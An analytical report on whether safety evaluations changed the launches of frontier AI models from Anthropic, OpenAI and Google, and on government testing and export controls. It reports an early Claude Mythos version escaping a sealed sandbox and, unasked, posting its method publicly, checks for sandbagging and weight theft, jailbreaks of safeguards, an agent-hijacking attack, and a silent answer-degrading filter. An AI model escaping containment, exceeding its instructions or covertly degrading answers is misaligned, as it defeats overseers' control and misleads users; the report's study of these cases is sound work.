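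Some evidence suggests that the filters worked. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a trial in which three groups of eight novices planned how to acquire a virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unprotected model, and the third had a protected model and a known method of bypassing its safeguards. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the protected model did no better than the internet group, despite having an extra day. The trial was small and tested only one bypass method, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other methods would be equally ineffective.

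### Work that began before the Opus 4 results

Anthropic had begun preparing these safeguards before it knew how Opus 4 would score. It had publicly described two-person approval for access to weights in July 2023, and its researchers published a paper on the filters in January 2025. In February, the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported that the model had given novices some uplift and that there was "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". Anthropic said it had already made significant progress in preparing them.

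After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not determined that the model needed them. Before releasing Opus 4, it paid outsiders to attack the new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Opus 4's own scores therefore probably did not lead Anthropic to adopt the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic would still have planned to use the safeguards if the scores had been somewhat lower, though a very low score might have changed its mind. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet results are a more likely cause, because they came before the decision, concerned the same danger, and Anthropic gave them as a reason for it. But they can't explain work that had started earlier. The most likely reason for that work is the threshold in the 2023 policy, because staff could see from it what protections a future model would need.

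In a February 2026 review of its policy, Anthropic similarly said that the policy had given it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards, and cited the filters as an example. The company benefits from this account, but the dates support it.

Nothing public suggests that Opus 4's launch date moved. Anthropic had not announced an earlier date, and it launched the model at a developer conference it had already scheduled. The safeguards seem to have been ready only shortly before the launch. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was still finalising them earlier in May. On 14 May, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard they had to meet. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo at the time: "We really don't want to impact customers." Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year, and Anthropic argued that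 the risk of losing customers over a blocked launch gave it a reason to finish the safeguards on time.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and carry out research for a user. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High for biology. OpenAI had no novice trial comparable to Anthropic's. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers with such a trial.

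OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) instead relies on question sets and expert assessments. The agent got the highest score so far on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, but still scored below the typical expert with a doctorate. It did no better than earlier models on virology questions. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, found it roughly equal to o3 except on tasks that depended on finding and combining many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5.

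Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could significantly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They expected beginners to struggle, partly because the agent's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. OpenAI's threshold concerned novices, so these findings did not clearly show that the agent exceeded it.

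OpenAI based its decision on the accumulation of small improvements. Each new model might seem only slightly more capable than the last, but several such steps could take the series over the threshold. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI made the designation when it did. The newsletter article *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* judged the agent similar to models such as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that the agent appeared riskier on certain tests. Both assessments are consistent with SecureBio's results, since the main improvement was in searching.

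The new safeguards included refusals, automatic flagging of suspicious requests for expert review, and faster action against misuse. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on X that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive protections (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Like Anthropic, OpenAI had begun this work earlier. It put an automatic biology monitor on o3 and o4-mini in April, and in June it said publicly that it expected future models to reach High and described its preparations. It had not announced a launch date for the agent that outsiders could compare with the actual one.

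*Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the precautionary rating as an example for other developers. But a High rating also requires strong security for the model's weights, and *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* noted that OpenAI did not say whether it had put the required controls in place. The visible safeguards therefore show only that OpenAI met part of the standard.

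OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later, on 7 August, and treated the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High on the same precautionary basis. It could reuse the safeguards it had built for the agent. In April, chief executive Sam Altman had postponed GPT-5 by a few months, but he attributed the delay to difficulties combining its features, the chance to improve the model, and the need for enough computing capacity. The biology rating probably determined which protections GPT-5 had, but it had no visible effect on the release date.

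### Google's alert on Deep Think

On 20 May 2025, Google announced Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. Google said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice, and that only trusted testers would have access in the meantime. On 1 August, it released Deep Think to subscribers on its most expensive plan.

Google reported in Deep Think's model card that the model had reached the early-warning alert for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but did not conclude that it had crossed the danger threshold. Google said its response was further evaluation and additional protections.

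The ten weeks of restricted access are a clearer effect than anything in the Opus 4 case, because Google announced the restriction and its reason at the start. But the reason was that Google had not finished testing, so the alert may have come later and caused none of the wait. Google was also still improving the product, which could account for some or all of the wait. The August version scored better on benchmarks than the one announced in May.

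### The delays to gpt-oss

OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, was a riskier release because the company would lose control of it once the weights were public. Apart from filtering the training data, OpenAI had few safeguards it could apply. A High rating could have led OpenAI to cancel the launch, rather than add protections as it did for ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI postponed the model twice. In June 2025, Altman said it would miss its planned release that month because researchers had made an unexpected discovery that was worth waiting for. On 11 July, a few days before the new launch date, he announced a second delay. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because it could not take the weights back once it had published them. OpenAI released two sizes of the model on 5 August, about three weeks after the missed July date.

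*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main safety experiment. The OpenAI researchers acted as a well-resourced attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model search the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag contests. They compared the altered versions with OpenAI's o3 and with other companies' open-weight models.

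Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, but it did not substantially advance them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model had not reached High. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

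The experiment was a much harder test than asking the finished model dangerous questions, because it measured what an attacker could do after the release. Its weakness was the comparison with o3, since OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in July even though it did only slightly better than o3 on much of the biology testing. If o3 was close to the High threshold, a score below o3's left little margin. The comparison with other open-weight models is more reassuring, because attackers could already download those.

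On the published evidence, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to test it, then released it on the basis of the results. The delay was still an effect of the evaluation programme, since a company with no interest in the results could have launched in July. However, the only evidence for the cause of the delay is Altman's statement. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the same day as that statement. OpenAI may therefore also have wanted time to improve its own model, though there is no public evidence of this.

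### What the safeguards cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, January 2025) found that a prototype of Anthropic's filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The prototype also raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more refusal in every 260 requests. Anthropic described the overhead of the launch version only as "moderate".

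Biologists were more likely than other users to notice the filters. In a separate experiment, Anthropic retrained a filter to block newly discovered attacks, and the share of graduate-level biology questions that it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These questions were unusually hard for the filter to judge, so the figures are weak evidence of how often it would wrongly block everyday questions. Researchers could apply for an exemption, but Anthropic had to vet each organisation by hand.

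To limit these drawbacks, Anthropic chose smaller filters for the launch version and aimed for fewer wrongful refusals than in its earlier tests. It acknowledged that this might make the system easier to defeat. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was trying to block only the most dangerous misuse, such as help with pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

Security and related jobs also occupied about 5.2% of Anthropic's employees, just above the bottom of the 5% to 10% range that the ASL-3 standard had anticipated. In 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had introduced ASL-3 at "reasonable costs". The safeguards were an expense, but a much smaller one than cancelling a flagship model would have been.

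### Forced safeguards or convenient timing

The table applies the scale of effects to each model. The last column gives the cause that the evidence best supports.

| Model | Effect | Launch date | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Safeguards added | No known change | The ASL-3 threshold and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reporting only | No known change | Results that Anthropic judged low enough for ASL-2 |
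| ChatGPT agent | Safeguards added | No known change | The High threshold and a series of small improvements |
| GPT-5 | Safeguards added, mostly reused | Postponed in April for other stated reasons | The precedent set by ChatGPT agent |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Access limited, then safeguards added | About ten weeks after the announcement | Unfinished testing, possibly with product work |
| gpt-oss | Launch delayed | About three weeks late | Additional testing, according to OpenAI |

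Companies may have built these safeguards only because of the tests. The safeguards closely matched the danger that the tests measured. Ordinary customers had little reason to want a filter for biological weapons, and some lost legitimate answers because of it. As a rough comparison, xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with strong biology capabilities and apparently added instructions against misuse only in late August.

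The other reading is that companies acknowledged the danger only once they had safeguards ready, so that the launch could go ahead. OpenAI's ratings fit this quite well. The difference in biology scores between o3 and ChatGPT agent was small, but in the three months between them the company had been preparing the protections that a High rating required. If it had rated o3 High in April, it might have had to delay that model. Anthropic also had considerable freedom to decide whether it was ready. It acknowledged that ASL-3 could be read more strictly, but chose a largely qualitative interpretation that required significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and judged for itself that it had met this requirement.

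The two readings are compatible, because a company can build a real safeguard in response to a threshold and also plan the work, interpret the standard and time the rating so that the threshold never interrupts a launch. For Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, this combination fits the evidence better than either reading alone. The testing programmes changed what the companies released, but there is no evidence that they changed whether or when those two models came out. To learn whether either company would have waited, outsiders would need a case in which the model was ready before its safeguards.

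Anthropic's later conduct counts against the most cynical version of the second reading. In May 2025 it said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed the stronger protections were unnecessary. Nine months later, the evidence remained ambiguous, and Anthropic was still maintaining and improving the safeguards. Dropping them would have been embarrassing, so keeping them doesn't prove that Anthropic believed in them, but a company that needed them only to get through a launch would have had less reason to keep paying for them.

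## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Claude Mythos Preview was far better at hacking than any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic did not yet have the safeguards it wanted for a public release. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, for defensive work. Nine weeks later, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with filters on dangerous subjects.

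### The review before internal use

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. With earlier models, Anthropic's staff could start using a new version once the tests run during training looked acceptable. According to the system card, Anthropic kept the first usable version of this model out of tools such as Claude Code, where a model edits files and runs commands, for another 24 hours of alignment testing.

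A team of alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen quick checks. For example, they tested whether the model would deliberately do badly on dangerous capability tests and whether they could pressure it into stealing its own weights. They also replayed a week of employees' coding requests. They found no evidence that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and staff began using it on 24 February.

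The review confirmed the decision to allow internal use. But Anthropic had added the review only because of what it saw in training, so early evidence of the model's capability did change the company's procedure, adding a day to it.

The review also missed the worst behaviour, which emerged only in later testing and internal use. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sealed computer and message the researcher. It did so, then, unasked, posted details of its method on obscure public websites. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first let staff use them. It says the 24-hour limit encouraged testers to look for blatant failures, and that they tested long working sessions too little. It still plans to repeat the review for future models.

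### What the hacking tests found

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the owner has not allowed. Mythos Preview's clearest improvement was in writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, on flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a separate comparison, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in which it placed each model on a simulated company network and measured how far the model got through a 32-step attack that would take a human about 20 hours.

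| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Fully patched open-source programs hijacked | 0 | 10 |
| Known software flaws reproduced from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The Firefox result is the most striking, but the test was easier than a real attack because the testers had removed the browser's sandbox, which limits what an exploit can reach. Nearly all the successful attempts also relied on the same two flaws. Even so, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably.

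Some older tests had become useless for judging the model. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag contests, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts. Carlini and colleagues therefore had it search real software for unreported flaws. They gave it a program's source code and a short instruction to find a vulnerability, then had another copy of the model check each report. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that included this discovery cost less than $20,000 in total.

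Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take control of a machine remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote rather than a controlled trial, but it is directly relevant to general release because most of the public has no security training either.

Outsiders could not check most of the discoveries, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic could not safely describe them. The company published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports, which will let readers later confirm that the reports existed in April. The AI Security Institute's results are easier to trust because Anthropic did not produce them. The institute found that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But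 its simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

### A decision the policy did not require

Anthropic said it withheld the model largely because of its hacking abilities. But it added in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." The policy's thresholds covered four dangers, none of which was hacking: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by a misaligned model, and the automation of research. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from these four dangers remained low.

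OpenAI had a threshold for hacking, but Anthropic had to decide whether to release Mythos Preview without such a rule. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model for hacking, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). If OpenAI had built Mythos Preview, its framework would probably have required it to add safeguards before release.

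People who think evaluations matter can cite this as one of their best cases. Anthropic's tests found a dangerous ability, and the company withheld its strongest model from paying customers even though its own policy would have allowed a launch. A company that ran tests only to comply with its policy would have had no reason to do that. The case also shows that counting only the times a threshold forced a company to act will underestimate the influence of testing.

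Sceptics can reply that the threshold system failed to cover the danger that mattered most. Anthropic had spent more than two years refining its policy, but its most important release decision rested entirely on its leaders' judgement. Other leaders, or the same ones under more commercial pressure, could have launched the model without breaking the policy. Anthropic's leaders could also end the restriction whenever they chose. The company said it would offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous outputs, but it set no measurable standard for those safeguards.

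Both arguments are sound. The test results probably changed the release, but the thresholds did not. This is almost the reverse of the Claude Opus 4 case, where the threshold led Anthropic to build safeguards before it had the model's results.

### The plan in the leaked drafts

On 26 March, before the announcement, Nolan reported that Anthropic had accidentally left draft blog posts about the model in a public data store. The drafts described the model as far ahead of any other in hacking, and included a plan to give organisations early access so that they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools.

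The people planning the launch therefore had the hacking findings at least 12 days before the announcement. This passes the hoop test, since findings that arrived after the plan could not have caused it. The drafts are also useful because Anthropic had not yet chosen to publish them, although they were drafts of publicity material rather than minutes of a meeting.

The plan in the drafts was less restrictive than the one Anthropic announced. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes a plan to expand access gradually through the API and quotes Anthropic as intending to make the model "much more efficient before any general release." In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic was apparently still considering a general release when it wrote the drafts. But no plan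 from before the hacking tests has become public, so outsiders can't tell whether the company originally intended an ordinary launch.

### Cost, publicity and chosen partners

Cost is the most serious rival explanation. In the leaked drafts, Anthropic described the model as "very expensive for us to serve". Once partners used up their free credits, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, five times the price of the later Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. The price fell during the same nine weeks that Anthropic prepared its safeguards, so either change could explain the timing of the wider release.

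However, cost does not explain the form of the restriction. A company that was only short of computing power could have charged a high price and sold to anyone willing to pay. Anthropic instead vetted organisations and limited them to cybersecurity work. In June, when it was still short of capacity, it rationed Fable 5 by price and subscription plan, but it applied the hacking filters to everyone, however much they paid.

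High costs might have prevented a general release in April even if the model had been poor at hacking. In that case, the test results were sufficient to keep the model from the public but not necessary. They were still needed to explain why defenders got it first and why Fable 5 had filters. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), members of Anthropic's testing team, make a similarly limited claim in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They call the model's skill at writing exploits "one of our primary motivations" for avoiding a general release.

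Another possibility is that Anthropic exaggerated the danger to attract attention. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing about a week before it launched Fable 5. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that the launch of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested the claim against the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index and compared the models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two had looked similar partly because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and because both models were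 near the maximum score on several tests. The review also notes that the version Anthropic gave its partners completed a second simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, which the model had failed to do in the AI Security Institute's original report.

Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But they were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million in credits available from Anthropic, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead developer saw no evidence that the model worked better than earlier tools.

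The review supports Anthropic's claims about the ability that seems to have worried it most. Anthropic published detailed results and let a government institute test the model, which suggests that publicity wasn't its main motive, though it may still have welcomed the attention. Whether a model is too dangerous to release depends on how well defended the world's software is when the model arrives, so being seven months ahead of a trend doesn't by itself make it too dangerous.

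The third suspicion is that Anthropic was rewarding its business partners. Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing the model, began with 11 outside organisations. Three of them, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, sell access to Claude through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which also took part, sell security products, so early access could have given them an advantage over competitors.

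But these companies also run or protect much of the software that attackers would most like to break into, and Google is one of Anthropic's main rivals. Anthropic initially gave access to more than 40 further organisations and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 more organisations and that the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. Commercial ties may have helped some organisations get early access, but they don't explain why Anthropic kept the model from its other large customers.

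### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released the next model of this class in two forms. Project Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which had no hacking filters. Everyone else could use Fable 5, which has classifiers to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

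In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the timing of the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". The published tests give that confidence some support. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the filters, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the filters on almost any request. The AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in brief testing. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make attacks slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone could use them widely.

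Anthropic also chose to block too much rather than wait for more precise filters. The effect was greatest in biology, where its earlier filters had covered only a narrow set of questions about weapons. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to a weaker model. Business customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

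The broad biology filter is another safeguard that changed in response to evidence without a model crossing the relevant threshold. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, describes an exercise in which two-person teams of biologists used Mythos 5 for 16 hours to develop plans that experts estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Two of the three teams of generalists did better than all three teams of specialists. No team worked without the model, so the time saved is only an estimate. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below its threshold for helping to create new weapons, but that this was "a much less clear judgment" than before. thezvi thought the model had probably reached the level of danger that the threshold was meant to identify.

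### The hidden safeguard

One of Fable 5's safeguards was to make the model less effective, without telling the user, on requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing the specialised chips that run them. According to the original 319-page system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic planned to do this by altering the request, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

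Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Many AI researchers were angry too. Although few requests were affected, they worried that any user who got a poor answer about machine learning could no longer be sure whether the error was deliberate. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* later used the case to argue that companies should guarantee how they run a model as well as how they train it.

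Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and said Opus 4.8 would visibly take over these requests, as it already did for requests about hacking and biology. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes the company's apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Anthropic explained that attackers can probe a visible filter to learn what triggers it, so it has to be broader than a hidden one and will catch more harmless requests. The company had chosen a hidden filter to launch quickly with few false alarms.

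Test results do not seem to have determined either the original safeguard or the change to it. Anthropic had found the model well below its threshold for automating AI research. The company said it was worried about speeding up less careful developers, but the safeguard also protected it from competitors, and its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build rival models. Anthropic changed the safeguard because of public criticism, and did so faster than developers have usually made changes in response to evaluations.

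### A delay and a staged launch

Mythos Preview itself was not delayed, because Anthropic never announced a date for general release and later said it did not plan one. The public has had to wait for other models with similar abilities. Fable 5 gave the public most of those abilities nine weeks after the first partners' access to Mythos Preview became public, although a US government order then made Fable 5 unavailable for a time. Access to the full hacking abilities still depends on vetting. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals and moved the Project Glasswing partners into one of them.

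Anthropic planned this as a staged launch; the leaked drafts already proposed starting with defenders and widening access later. It probably also delayed ordinary customers' access to a model of this class. The hacking findings could account for at most nine weeks of delay after the April announcement, and perhaps less, because Anthropic also had to make the model cheaper to run. The evidence is much stronger for limited access and added safeguards than for any particular length of delay.

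## Government testing and government orders

Anthropic decided for itself how to restrict Mythos Preview, but a US government order led it to switch off Fable 5 against its wishes in June 2026, three days after release. Before then, the British and American governments had tried to influence launches mainly through two testing institutes, which could warn developers about a model but left the decision to them.

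### What the institutes could do

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US government set up a similar body, US AISI, inside the Commerce Department, and in 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Both institutes relied on developers to cooperate, and a developer that disliked a finding could still release its model. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that this testing is voluntary and that many other leading developers later joined. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and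 UK AISI* (2025) also describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 during "a limited period of access" of unstated length. The version they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. Staff first ran draft tests on a small set of tasks to find technical problems that might make the model look weaker than it was. They fixed what they could, ran the full set, fixed more problems and ran it again. They spent much less on each task than a human would have cost, so a determined user might get better results from the model.

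The same report warns readers not to take the results to mean that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model, so OpenAI could not have overruled them.

The institutes published some of their results, but UK AISI kept its biology findings on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those findings worried the institute or whether the developers acted on them.

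### The joint tests of late 2024

US AISI and UK AISI published their first joint test of a model, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, in November 2024. They followed it in December with *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Both times, they gave the developer their findings before the release. They published the findings 28 days after Anthropic released its model on 22 October and 13 days after OpenAI released o1 on 5 December.

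The table compares each model with the best of several models that were already available.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" hacking tasks solved (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improvement made to machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
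| Software engineering tasks completed (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks completed (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On the machine-learning test, 100% means matching the largest improvement humans had made. The figure for o1 on the apprentice tasks comes from the technical report, while the institutes' web summary gives 36%. Problems with o1's use of software tools may have lowered some of its scores.

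Most of the differences were small. o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges in the US hacking set, and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes calculated uncertainty from the variation between tasks, and their method gives o1's score of 45% a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The clearest sign of a new ability was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models could.

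In biology, both models performed about as well as models already on sale. Claude scored well below human experts on most of the question sets, but it sometimes beat them when US AISI gave it specialist software for analysing biological data. This was the capability result most likely to make a developer hesitate, but it came from a pilot method, and the institute called all its findings preliminary.

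The safeguard tests on Claude went worse. US AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks, and most of them got the model to give answers it should have refused. UK AISI also used private methods and found that it could routinely get past the safeguards. Anthropic had these findings and released the model anyway. Under the scheme Bowen and colleagues proposed, the release was defensible if the model's abilities were not dangerous. The institutes added that other AI systems had the same weakness, so the result probably did not surprise Anthropic.

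Neither company is known to have changed its launch because of these tests. On the public evidence, both releases were ratifications.

### Weaknesses fixed in 2025

The institutes had a more visible effect the following year, when OpenAI let them attack its safeguards over several months. From May 2025, UK AISI tested the protections against biological misuse that OpenAI planned for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute prototype safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and versions of the models that did not refuse requests. It also let the institute read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and turned off some protections so that the institute could test others separately.

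The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would find a way past the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and the institute would try again. It filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI retrained some of its filters, corrected mistakes in how it enforced its policies, and closed gaps that let harmful material enter or leave the product unchecked. By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but the search required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

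CAISI used early access to ChatGPT agent to study its design, then attacked the released product. Its staff found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. By combining them with a method of hijacking the agent, they could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

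These are some of the clearest documented cases of influence. Each fix closely matched a finding, and OpenAI probably would not have made the same repairs that week without the reports. But the tests concerned safeguards and product security. CAISI's attack showed a danger to the agent's users but did not show whether the agent could help someone make a weapon.

The timing is less clear. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that engineers made fixes before ChatGPT agent's launch in response to red-team findings. Some of those findings came from 16 researchers with relevant doctorates whom OpenAI itself had recruited. They submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded the company's risk thresholds. The government work continued after the launch. UK AISI was still testing when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and the flaws CAISI found were in a product that customers were already using.

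There is no public account of either institute's findings delaying a launch. OpenAI describes its collaboration with UK AISI as continuous rather than tied to any one release. Continuous testing makes delays less likely, even when the testing is useful, because the developer can fix weaknesses as testers find them, including after launch.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government took a more direct role in 2026, after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, and acted on two companies' models within a few weeks.

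| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on early government access to frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group |
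| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

The executive order set out a voluntary process. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the government would have 30 days to review a very capable model before release. Models that met certain benchmarks would count as "covered frontier models", and their developers would work with the government and selected partners to protect critical infrastructure. The benchmarks did not exist yet, and they would be classified, so the public might never see them.

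Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

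The order did not mention American customers, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone late that Friday (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department had regularly sent letters of this kind to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. The likely legal basis was a 2018 law that lets the department restrict exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and were not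 required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### What evidence prompted the order

The immediate cause seems to have been a report that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

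Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner in Project Glasswing. They had used the technique to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The Amazon report was therefore closer to a safeguard test than to a dangerous capability evaluation. Anthropic argued that it revealed no dangerous ability. The company repeated the work with weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

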